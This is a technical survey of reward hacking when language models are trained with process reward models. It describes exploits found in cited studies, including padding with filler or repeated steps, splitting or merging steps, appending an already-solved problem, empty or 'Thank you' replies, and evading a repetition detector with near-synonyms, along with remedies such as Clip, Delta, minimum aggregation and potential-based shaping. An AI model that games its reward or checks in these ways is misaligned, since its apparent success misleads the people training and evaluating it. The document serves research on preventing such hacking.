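Gao and colleagues ran into the survival bonus in October 2024, when they added a PRM's step scores to the reward for correct answers. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The reward for a correct answer was 5, the step scores had a weight of 1, and the KL coefficient was 0.1. They trained the PRM from the same model, using labels generated automatically as in *Math-Shepherd*.

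As training went on, solutions grew longer and their steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One solution, to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, opened with five steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. These steps contain no mathematics, but their scores add up to 4.78, almost as much as a right answer adds. Later steps included an emoji, "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The solution's return was 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps, since no step can score above 1 and a right answer adds only 5.

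The PRM rated the one-word steps as poor and made only a small error there, but adding up the step scores still turned those poor ratings into extra reward. By contrast, the PRM clearly overrated the headings at the start.

The starting model solved 24.90% of the test problems in the MATH benchmark. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.58%, but adding the raw PRM scores lowered it to 11.16% after only one of the five planned passes through the training problems.

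### Why charging for length was not enough

An obvious remedy is to penalize length. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of this on solutions they had padded by hand. They added nonsense such as "Step done" to the end of a correct solution, repeated one of its middle steps, or repeated its last sentence, which states the answer. A sound reward should not score any of these padded solutions higher than the original.

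A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each step, so it deters only padding that scores below that amount. With a penalty of 0.5, a filler step that scores 0.15 lowers the total by 0.35, but a copy of a good step that scores 0.9 still raises it by 0.4. Raising the penalty to 0.9 removes that gain, but a genuine step that scores 0.7 then lowers the total by 0.2, so the policy gets a higher reward by leaving it out. In the tests, all three kinds of padding still increased the penalised reward, though repeating the last sentence did so only with enough copies.

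Length normalisation averages the step scores instead of summing them, but it didn't stop the policy from repeating its last sentence. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.8. Adding ten copies of a closing sentence that scores 0.95 raises it to about 0.92. Padding can now add less than 1 to the reward, so it can't outweigh a correct answer worth 5, but the policy can still raise its reward without solving anything.

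They also tried the group normalisation from *DeepSeekMath*, which only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes through the data and fell to 12.36% after five. Steps that score above the group's mean still have positive values, and those values still add up.

### Clip and Delta

The two repairs that worked both put a ceiling on the return. Clip chooses a threshold η, subtracts it from each step score, and sets anything still above zero to zero:

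$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

The faulty pen solution from earlier has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the clipped rewards are 0, 0, −0.6 and −0.3. A filler step scored at 0.15 now lowers the total by 0.65, and a copy of a good step adds nothing. Clip is in effect a length penalty with the added rule that no step's reward can be positive.

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. For a solution with $K$ steps,

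$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because the check on the final answer already covers it. To find the return from step $k$ onward, add up the rewards:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Every score after $r_k$ is added once and subtracted once, so only $r_k$ is left. In the pen solution the Delta rewards are 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, and the returns from each step are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, compared with 2.5, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.5 under plain summation. The correct multiplication in step 2 now has the same return whatever follows it, and the return for the faulty subtraction in step 3 is just that step's own low score.

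The return for the whole solution is the first step's weighted score plus the reward for a correct answer. In this set-up it can never exceed 1 + 5 = 6, however many steps the solution has. The total still includes the first score, so Delta may still change which policy is best, a question covered in the section after next.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, most probable token each time (%) | Accuracy, random sampling (%) |
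|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| With raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The repairs clearly stop the damage, but it is less certain whether the PRM then adds anything. The best result beats training on correct answers by 0.86 points, and each score has a chance error of about 0.65 points on a test set of 5,000 problems. The team repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the models always output the most probable token, the change in accuracy on MATH ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points. With random sampling, accuracy rose for all six, by between 0.4 and 1.8 points, which suggests a real but small benefit.

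Padding has since appeared in a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained it on summed step rewards with no check on the answers. With two existing kinds of PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the solutions filled up with repeated phrases. In one solution, the model worked through most of an arithmetic sequence problem, then wrote near-identical lines about "the first 9 terms" over and over.

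Their fix gives a step the reward $\log(1-h)$, where $h$ is the estimated probability that the solution first goes wrong at that step. This reward is never above zero, so filler can't raise the total. A step with $h$ = 0.02 lowers the total by 0.02, and one with $h$ = 0.8 lowers it by 1.61. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. A model trained with this reward and no verified answers scored 77.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary PRM and 76.2% for verified answers alone.

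### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, changed the aggregation rule itself. They pointed out that people usually choose between finished solutions by the minimum score but train on the sum. Their method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), trains on the minimum as well. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

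$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to and including the worst one share its score, since they led to it. Steps after it get nothing, because they didn't affect the minimum.

PURE's step scores can be negative. Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Under summation, the returns are 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, so even the faulty third step has a positive return. Under the minimum, the returns are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Adding ten filler steps that score 0.6 each raises the sum from 1.9 to 7.9 but leaves the minimum at −0.5.

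Existing training code expects to add rewards up, so PURE reweights the scores in a way that makes their sum come close to the minimum:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax over the negated scores, so the lowest score gets the most weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how much. At PURE's setting of 0.1, the four scores above give a sum of −0.5000, and the ten fillers raise it only to −0.4998. At a temperature of 1, the sum would be 0.08 and the fillers would raise it to 0.42, so a loose approximation of the minimum would again reward padding. In runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of 0.1 gave an average benchmark score of 45.6%, while 0.01 and 1 both gave 42.8%.

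A product of scores would also stay bounded, but Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote in a blog post on the same project that they rejected it for two reasons. A product can't handle negative scores, since two bad steps at −0.5 multiply to a positive 0.25. It also shrinks towards zero in long solutions even when every step is good, so fifty steps at 0.9 give about 0.005.

### What PURE achieved

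The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems. The PRM learned from the human labels in PRM800K. It was strong for its time, with the best average score among the models compared on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution.

Under summation, training collapsed at step 25, even when 10% of the problems also carried a reward for verified answers. By step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum instead of the sum, the PRM alone reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from verified answers alone, and it reached a given accuracy in roughly 30% as many training steps. The PRM combined with verified answers on 10% of the problems reached 53.3%.

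That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost all of the lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combined reward scored 82.5% there and each of the others 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three rewards average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show what happened later in training.

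When the PRM was the only reward, hacking still occurred, but later. Near step 270, the step rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that used only the PRM and concluded that it was inevitable in that setting. Pan and colleagues state in their survey that PURE solves the bias that summation creates. That is fair for the bias towards high-scoring steps, but the policy learned other ways to raise the score.

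Training on summed step scores can also be stable. The team's training records, *Logs of PURE*, include a stable run with summation that reached 51.2%, in which all 8,000 problems had verified answers. Gao and colleagues also rewarded every correct answer, at five times the weight of a step, but their policy still padded. The two set-ups differ in the PRM, the algorithm and the labels, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. One plausible reason is the scale of the scores. When bad steps score below zero, filler has to look reasonably good to raise the total, whereas on a scale from 0 to 1 any filler raises it.

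The same records cast doubt on any simple rule about how many verified answers are needed. When the minimum was used, the average was 48.3% with 80 verified answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. These differences again depend largely on AMC23.

### Three exploits and a late collapse

Cheng and colleagues sorted the hacking they saw into three kinds, each with its own cause. In one kind, which appeared when step scores were summed, the policy planned a solution but never carried it out. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms equal to 12, a trained policy wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use. The last step was to add up the results, but the policy never substituted the numbers to calculate the final value.

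In a nine-step solution from a real training example, the first three steps set out a plan and the other six carried it out with some errors. Under summation, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every later step had a negative return, even though one of them had a step score of 0.90. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely, and enough such updates leave only the plan. Under the minimum, all nine steps had negative returns, and the first incorrect step received the largest penalty.

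Agents can also collect process reward by calling tools without finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents that received extra reward for useful behaviour in each turn, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. After update 30, this process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished work fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. The average score was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome reward alone, so the early process reward made little difference.

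In PURE's next kind of exploit, the policy wrote its whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines that the PRM used as step boundaries. One such answer, a long coordinate geometry solution, gave the length of a median as √545, when it is 30. The exploit arose because the team had tried computing the advantage with a baseline that subtracts the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. If that average is 0.2, a one-step solution with a total reward of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.4, while a five-step solution with the same total has 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Computing the baseline over tokens, and dividing by the maximum permitted length, removed the incentive.

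The remaining exploit was the most common when the PRM was the only reward. The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM of this type scores each step without access to later ones. A polite opening gets a high score because a perfect solution might follow, and the score doesn't change if none does. When the response is a single harmless step, the minimum over step scores is that step's high score. The team considered this unavoidable with PRMs of this design and relied on verified answers to counter it.

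Verified answers can also reinforce repetition. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled step rewards and 10% verified answers, training went well for 360 steps, and only wrong solutions were highly repetitive. At step 361, some solutions with the right answer also began to repeat text until they hit the length limit. The answer check accepted them, so each token of the repeated text received the positive advantage that comes with a correct answer. Accuracy collapsed within five gradient updates, by step 365.

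The team then tried giving no reward to correct solutions that a repetition detector flagged. The detector looked for identical stretches of text, so the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms. Using the minimum step score as the reward didn't discourage this padding either, because repeating a correct step leaves the minimum unchanged.

### What a bounded return leaves open

The table compares the incentives using the four scores from the PURE example. It leaves out the reward for a correct answer and sets the Clip threshold to 0.8.

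| Solution | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9, 0.8, −0.5, 0.7 | 1.9 | −1.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| With ten fillers at 0.6 added | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| With ten copies of the first step added | 10.9 | −1.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| First step only, then stop | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under Clip, Delta and the minimum, padding no longer raises the reward. But under Clip and the minimum, the policy now does best by stopping after one good step. An extra step can never raise the lowest score and may reduce it, so the bias is now towards short replies. Delta doesn't reward a one-step reply, but a two-step reply gets the full 0.9. Under all three rules, only the reward for the answer favours finishing the problem.

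Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) independently reran PURE's code in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, and their results support this. They used their own PRM, also trained on the PRM800K labels, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training under the minimum collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, compared with 270 in the original work. Their learning rate was twice what Cheng and colleagues used for PRM-only runs, which may explain part of the difference. The policy ended up writing empty or almost empty replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. A PRM trained without human labels did better, although with one model the policy learned to write a sensible opening sentence and stop.

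Adding verified answers on 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent the collapse or even delay it. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hacking began earlier with them than without. A rough calculation may explain why so few answers can fail. Suppose an honest policy is right 80% of the time and its worst step scores 0.5 on average. If a correct answer earns 1 but only a tenth of the problems have a check, an empty reply loses 0.08 per problem on average. It gains 0.15 because the PRM gives it 0.65 instead of 0.5, so it scores better overall. If the PRM scored empty replies less than 0.08 above the honest policy's worst step, honest replies would still score better, which could be why the same 10% worked for one team and not for the other. With a check on every problem, the empty reply would lose 0.8.

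## Averaging and counting steps: splitting, merging and appended solutions

Averaging the step scores keeps the reward bounded however long a solution becomes. But an average divides by the number of steps, which the policy usually controls. It can write the pen calculation as one line, "5 × 12 − 17 = 43", or spread the same mathematics over six lines. If the reward depends on the step count, the policy can change its reward just by changing the layout.

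### Who decides where a step ends

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that divides a whole solution into segments and assigns each one a reward. In practice, the policy often determines the segments, because the PRM scores the text between line breaks or markers that the policy writes.

According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), the field has no principled way to tell where one thought ends and the next begins. Cutting at fixed marks can also hurt honest solutions, because a badly placed cut can make a valid partial step look wrong. This is a particular problem in code, where a line often makes sense only inside the block around it.

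### Four rewards from one PRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a policy controls its own step boundaries in *SPARK* (the method was later renamed ScalePRM). To make training data for their PRM, they had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and a majority vote decided each step's label. The team fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 of these checks. The resulting generative PRM writes a short rationale for each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

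The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first learned to imitate 113,000 solutions that enclosed each step in one pair of tags and the final answer in another. The team then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem. The policy wrote the step tags itself, so it controlled where each step began and ended.

Let $y$ be 1 if the PRM's final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Let $F$ be 1 if the solution passes a format check and 0 otherwise, and suppose the PRM marks $k$ of the $n$ steps correct. The simplest reward uses only the verdict:

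$$r_{\text{verdict}} = F\,y$$

Rahman and colleagues call this reward "process-aware", because the PRM writes its judgements of the steps before it gives the verdict. The step-augmented reward adds the share of correct steps:

$$r_{\text{step-aug}} = F\,(0.4\,\tfrac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y)$$

Selective advantage starts from the verdict-only advantage $A$ of the whole solution. It keeps $A$ only for tokens in steps where the PRM's mark agrees with its sign:

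$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct, or } A < 0 \text{ and it is incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A sound step in a failed solution then escapes the penalty, and a faulty step in a successful one earns no credit.

The global step reward comes from *RL Tango* (2025). Each step earns $c_j/n$, where $c_j$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. Training normalises these rewards with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the steps in the group, adds them up from the current step onward, and blends the sum with the verdict-only advantage:

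$$\hat{A}_k = 0.8\,A + 0.2\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{c_j/n-\mu}{\sigma}$$

### Splitting steps to dilute an error

Under the step-augmented reward, a solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 for its steps. If the policy splits the same work into 20 steps and the error stays in one of them, the solution earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although it is no better.

A gain of 0.08 can have a large effect, even though it is small compared with the 0.6 for a good verdict, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem get the verdict "no", and eight of them earn 0.30 while the other eight earn 0.38. The mean is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Cutting the weight on the steps from 0.4 to 0.04 would leave these advantages unchanged, because the reward differences and the standard deviation would shrink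 by the same factor. Whenever all the verdicts in a group agree, the share of correct steps alone determines the update, however small its weight.

In the experiment, the step count and the training reward rose together. One problem asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 at step 270, with lines such as "Consider the number 17 in base *b*" counted as separate steps. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. Splitting can still help the policy here, because a step the PRM wrongly rejects lowers the reward by 0.021 in the shorter solution but only 0.010 in the longer one. The step-augmented reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four.

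Selective advantage involves no averaging, yet the number of steps grew even more. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. This probably matters because the formula penalizes only the steps marked incorrect in a failed solution. If a four-step solution has one wrong step, the penalty falls on about a quarter of the text. If the same text is split into 20 steps and the error stays within one of them, the penalty falls on about a twentieth. If the PRM marks no step incorrect, the failed solution receives no penalty.

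### Putting the whole solution in one step

The global step reward had the opposite effect, and the policy ended up putting its entire solution in a single pair of step tags. If that one step is marked correct, the solution earns 1/1, the highest possible score.

A solution of four correct steps also earns 1 in total, so the division alone doesn't explain the collapse. Much of it comes from the normalisation. If a group has three four-step solutions and one single-step solution, and the PRM marks every step correct, the 12 steps of the longer solutions earn 0.25 each and the single step earns 1. Over all 13 steps the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The single step gets a step advantage of +3.46, while tokens in the longer solutions get between −1.15 (first step) and −0.29 (last step). All four solutions are equally good, but the update makes the one-step layout more likely.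 PURE's one-step exploit arose similarly, because training subtracted a baseline once per step.

A mismatch between the policy's tags and the PRM's step divisions made the problem worse. The PRM still split the single tagged step into several parts and usually marked the first part correct, so the policy could keep receiving a positive step reward with $n = 1$.

*RL Tango* introduced the division by step count to remove any bias about how many steps a solution should have. It reported an average relative improvement of 25.5% on five competition benchmarks over training on final answers alone. Its verifier (the model that judges the steps) was trained alongside the policy and lost reward when its step numbering didn't match the solution's. Rahman and colleagues used a fixed PRM, which may be why the same formula failed for them.

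### Appending a problem that is already solved

The policy also controls what counts as the solution. In runs without the format check, it attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem it could solve, and the PRM judged the addition instead.

In one example, the question was how long a walk takes, and the policy answered 2.5 minutes when the correct answer was 204. It then multiplied a two-entry matrix by −½, boxed the result, and repeated the multiplication. The PRM gave the response a reward of 1.0. With this trick, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the test benchmarks fell to nearly zero. With an outcome reward model trained on the same data, training did not collapse until about step 400, but the collapse was sudden.

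*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) independently found the same exploit without a PRM. Its reward was self-certainty, which measures how confident a language model is in the text of an answer. When a fixed copy of the starting model computed the score, the policy began appending an already-solved problem at around update 100. Its responses grew sharply longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable in that experiment when the current policy computed the score. But when Rahman and colleagues ran the method, accuracy collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give wrong answers confidently.

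### With the repairs in place

The format check requires exactly one answer tag, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer. A solution that fails gets no reward, and this now includes any solution with an appended problem that has its own boxed result. The team also added a penalty on steps to the rewards that use step marks, but they don't give its formula. The verdict-only reward doesn't depend on the step count, so it needs no such penalty.

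Selective advantage reached an average accuracy of 44.0% on three benchmarks: MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition. The global step reward reached 41.2% and the verdict alone 41.1%. Training on answers checked against the answer key reached about 38%, less than training with a learned scorer that had never seen the correct answers.

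The verdict-only policy's lead over the verified-answer policy looks real, at least for this model and these problems. In the single-answer results, it solved just one more problem in each AIME edition, out of only 30. But the paper also reports accuracy averaged over 16 attempts per problem, a steadier measure. On that measure, the three-benchmark averages work out to 44.3% for the verdict-only policy and 40.3% for the verified-answer policy.

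This result doesn't show that a PRM is generally a better reward than an answer key. This PRM was twice the policy's size and was trained on the checks of a still larger model, so its judgments could reflect knowledge that a match with the answer key does not. The written rationales also mattered a great deal, since a PRM trained to mark steps without explaining them reached only 34.0%, and the outcome reward model reached 33.5%. Still, the result is evidence against the view that training on a PRM must end in hacking, because the same PRM that gave near-zero accuracy without the format check beat the verified answers once the check was added.

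### Closing the hole or moving it

The table below gives the step part of the reward for one faulty solution in three layouts. The last column assumes that the PRM misses the error when the whole solution is in one step. The verdict is "yes" only if the PRM finds no error.

| Rule | Four steps, one wrong | Same text in 20 steps, one wrong | One step, error overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 × share of correct steps | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
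| Sum of ±1 marks ÷ step count | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Minimum (correct = 1, incorrect = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Final verdict only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy gains nothing by splitting steps under the minimum or the final verdict. None of the four protects against an error that the PRM misses in one long step. The format check has a similar gap, since it counts boxed results without testing whether they answer the question. A policy could in principle solve an easier problem and box only that answer, and the PRM would have to detect the substitution.

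A penalty on the number of steps tends to replace one exploit with another. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used such a penalty to shorten the output of reasoning models. They had no PRM and treated each paragraph as a step. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, minus 0.01 for every step beyond the fewest in any correct solution to the same problem. At first the policy dropped redundant steps, as intended. Later it began merging several steps into one paragraph, so the number of paragraphs fell while their average length rose. If the shortest correct solution has four paragraphs, a ten-paragraph solution can avoid its 0.06 penalty by deleting six paragraph breaks without cutting any words. Wu and colleagues responded by ending training once the outputs stopped getting shorter, which avoids the exploit but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

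*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) tries to make the number of steps irrelevant by merging neighbouring steps that have the same mark into one "thought" with a single reward. For example, steps marked correct, correct, incorrect, correct become three thoughts, and there are still three if the policy splits the correct steps further. This handles splitting well, but it can't separate steps that the policy has already merged.

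*PRPO* (2026) splits a solution at a chosen number of points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, with a minimum distance between cuts. Because the cuts don't depend on formatting, adding tags or line breaks doesn't directly create more segments. Training could in principle shift the cuts, since they depend on the policy's own uncertainty, but *PRPO* found that the peaks in uncertainty became more distinct during training.

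If each sentence counts as a step, the policy can still change the number of steps by writing more or fewer sentences. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) used a checker to score whether each sentence was faithful to a source text. The policy learned to add correct sentences that gave no new information, so the paper introduced a penalty for any correct sentence that closely resembled an earlier one.

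*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, still takes a plain average of step scores so that longer runs earn no extra reward for their length. But extra steps that score above the average raise it, as repeated closing sentences did in tests by Gao and colleagues.

Another approach is to reward changes in a score, as Delta does. *ViStep-RL* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on measured progress before and after a step, and proves that only such differences give no net reward for losing progress and regaining it. The next section covers the general theory.

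Step boundaries can disappear even under difference rewards. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for each rise in a judge's score from one section of its solution to the next. They split the solutions at a heading mark that appeared in 98.3% of the model's responses before training. After training, many responses had one such mark or none, which left the judge with little to compare. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a rule that gave overlong responses no reward, because the marks survived in a run without it. That run also used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The reward formula may have contributed, since it gives the first section its own score minus the final one, which is negative whenever the solution improves later and zero if there is only one section.

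## Step rewards designed to leave the best policy unchanged

The simulated bicycle rider would have gained nothing by circling if the penalty for moving away from the goal had equalled the reward for moving closer. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem about which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged in every task. The theorem also explains why summing step scores goes wrong.

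### Paying for changes in a potential

The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the policy moves from $s$ to $s'$, the shaping term pays

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding this term does not change the set of best policies.

Suppose a bicycle rides in a loop, and its distance from the goal goes from 10 metres to 9, 8, 9 and back to 10. Let the potential be the negative of the distance, with no discounting.

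| Move | Bonus of 1 per metre of approach | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | 1 | +1 |
| 9 to 8 | 1 | +1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 |

The proof adds up the discounted shaping terms along any path of $N$ moves:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts from $s_0$. Shaping therefore shifts all returns by the same amount and can't change their order. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best ones, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

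With discounting, a lap can still earn shaping reward, about 0.39 for the lap above if γ is 0.99. But standing still for four moves earns the same, and over unlimited time, circling forever and riding straight to the goal both earn 10 in shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that single moves around a loop may earn reward, but no policy can raise its overall return by looping.

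The other half of the theorem is that this form is necessary. If the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to new states or about the original reward, no other shaping term that depends only on a single move is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Another term can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, an extra 0.5 for an action that was already the best one changes nothing. But the designer has to show this for each such task.

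Rewards written by language models usually come without an argument that they leave the best policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its own generated rewards have no such guarantee, and that even a milestone bonus the agent can collect only once may change which path scores best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) gives the same warning about Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward. It recommends that designers either use a potential or justify not using one.

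### The last state must have zero potential

When a task ends, the total still includes the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which the policy can influence by choosing where to end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the ending with no reward scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.1.

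The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever potential the policy has built up. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

This condition matters more than loops do for language models. In the original theorem, the potential depends only on the current state, while a PRM scores an action (the newest step), and the score also depends on the earlier steps. One fix is to define the state as the whole text so far, which includes both the newest step and the earlier ones. Each step makes the text longer, so a solution can never return to an earlier state, and loops in the strict sense are impossible.

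Suppose the potential is the running total of the step scores. Each score is then exactly the change in potential, so even plain summation has the required form, except at the last step. The faulty pen solution, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, has a potential of 2.0 before its last step. The theorem requires a reward of −2.0 for that step, which brings the total to zero. Plain summation gives 0.5 instead, for a total of 2.5. Padding raises the running total, and plain summation never subtracts that gain.

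By the same test, Delta, whose step rewards are the differences between neighbouring scores, does not preserve the best policy, because the total still includes the score of the first step, which the policy writes. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a correct answer was worth 5 and a step score at most 1, so by the bound on bonuses given earlier, Delta could have lowered accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

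### Giving every score back

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, developed this way of cancelling bonuses into a general method. They applied it to intrinsic motivation, which gives an agent bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations. These bonuses often depend on the agent's whole history, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. The simplest version of the method gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts them all at the last step.

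Generalised reward matching lets the designer choose when the repayments happen. If $F_t$ is the original bonus at step $t$, the corrected bonus is

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i$$

The matching function $m_{t,i}$ is the fraction of bonus $i$ that the agent repays at step $t$. The proof requires that the fractions for each bonus add up to 1 and that no repayment comes before its bonus. It also assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. Forbes and colleagues prove that this method covers every potential-based term that preserves the best policies.

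*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to PRMs. With no discounting, the adapted method subtracts the solution's mean step score from each step score. This spreads the offset for each score evenly over all the steps, including any that come before the scored step. The paper drops the condition on timing and reports a proof that the best policy is unchanged. If a PRM gives four steps 1, 1, −1 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5.

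| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repaid at the last step | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mean subtracted | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The corrected total is zero for a solution of any length, so finished solutions differ in reward only through the answer check. Adding ten steps that each score 1 would raise the raw total from 2 to 12, but the corrected total would stay at zero.

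Subtracting the mean gives less protection when an algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onward, as PPO and the step-level version of GRPO do. With the mean subtracted, the faulty third step has a return of −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, before any reward for the answer. The ten extra steps raise the mean to 0.86, and the third step's return rises to −0.29. Padding can therefore still raise the returns of later steps, although it can't raise the total. Crediting every step with the whole solution's total would prevent this, but the step scores would then have no effect.

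Subtracting all the step scores at the last step also closes the gap, with a similar drawback. The return from the third step is then −2, the negative of the sum of the two scores before it, regardless of the third step's score or what follows. An algorithm that uses complete returns therefore learns nothing about a step from that step's own score. The scores can still guide an algorithm that responds to nearby rewards before it has learned to expect the later subtraction. Forbes and colleagues rely on this delay and consider it an advantage of subtracting the scores late.

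### Correcting only the scores that change the ranking

Extra rewards can leave the best policy unchanged without adding up to zero. If one action leads to a reward of 1 and another to nothing, an extra 0.5 for the better action widens the gap between their returns, but the better action is still the best. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that some extra rewards preserve the best policy but can't be reproduced by any potential of the earlier kind. Their method, ADOPS, allows such rewards.

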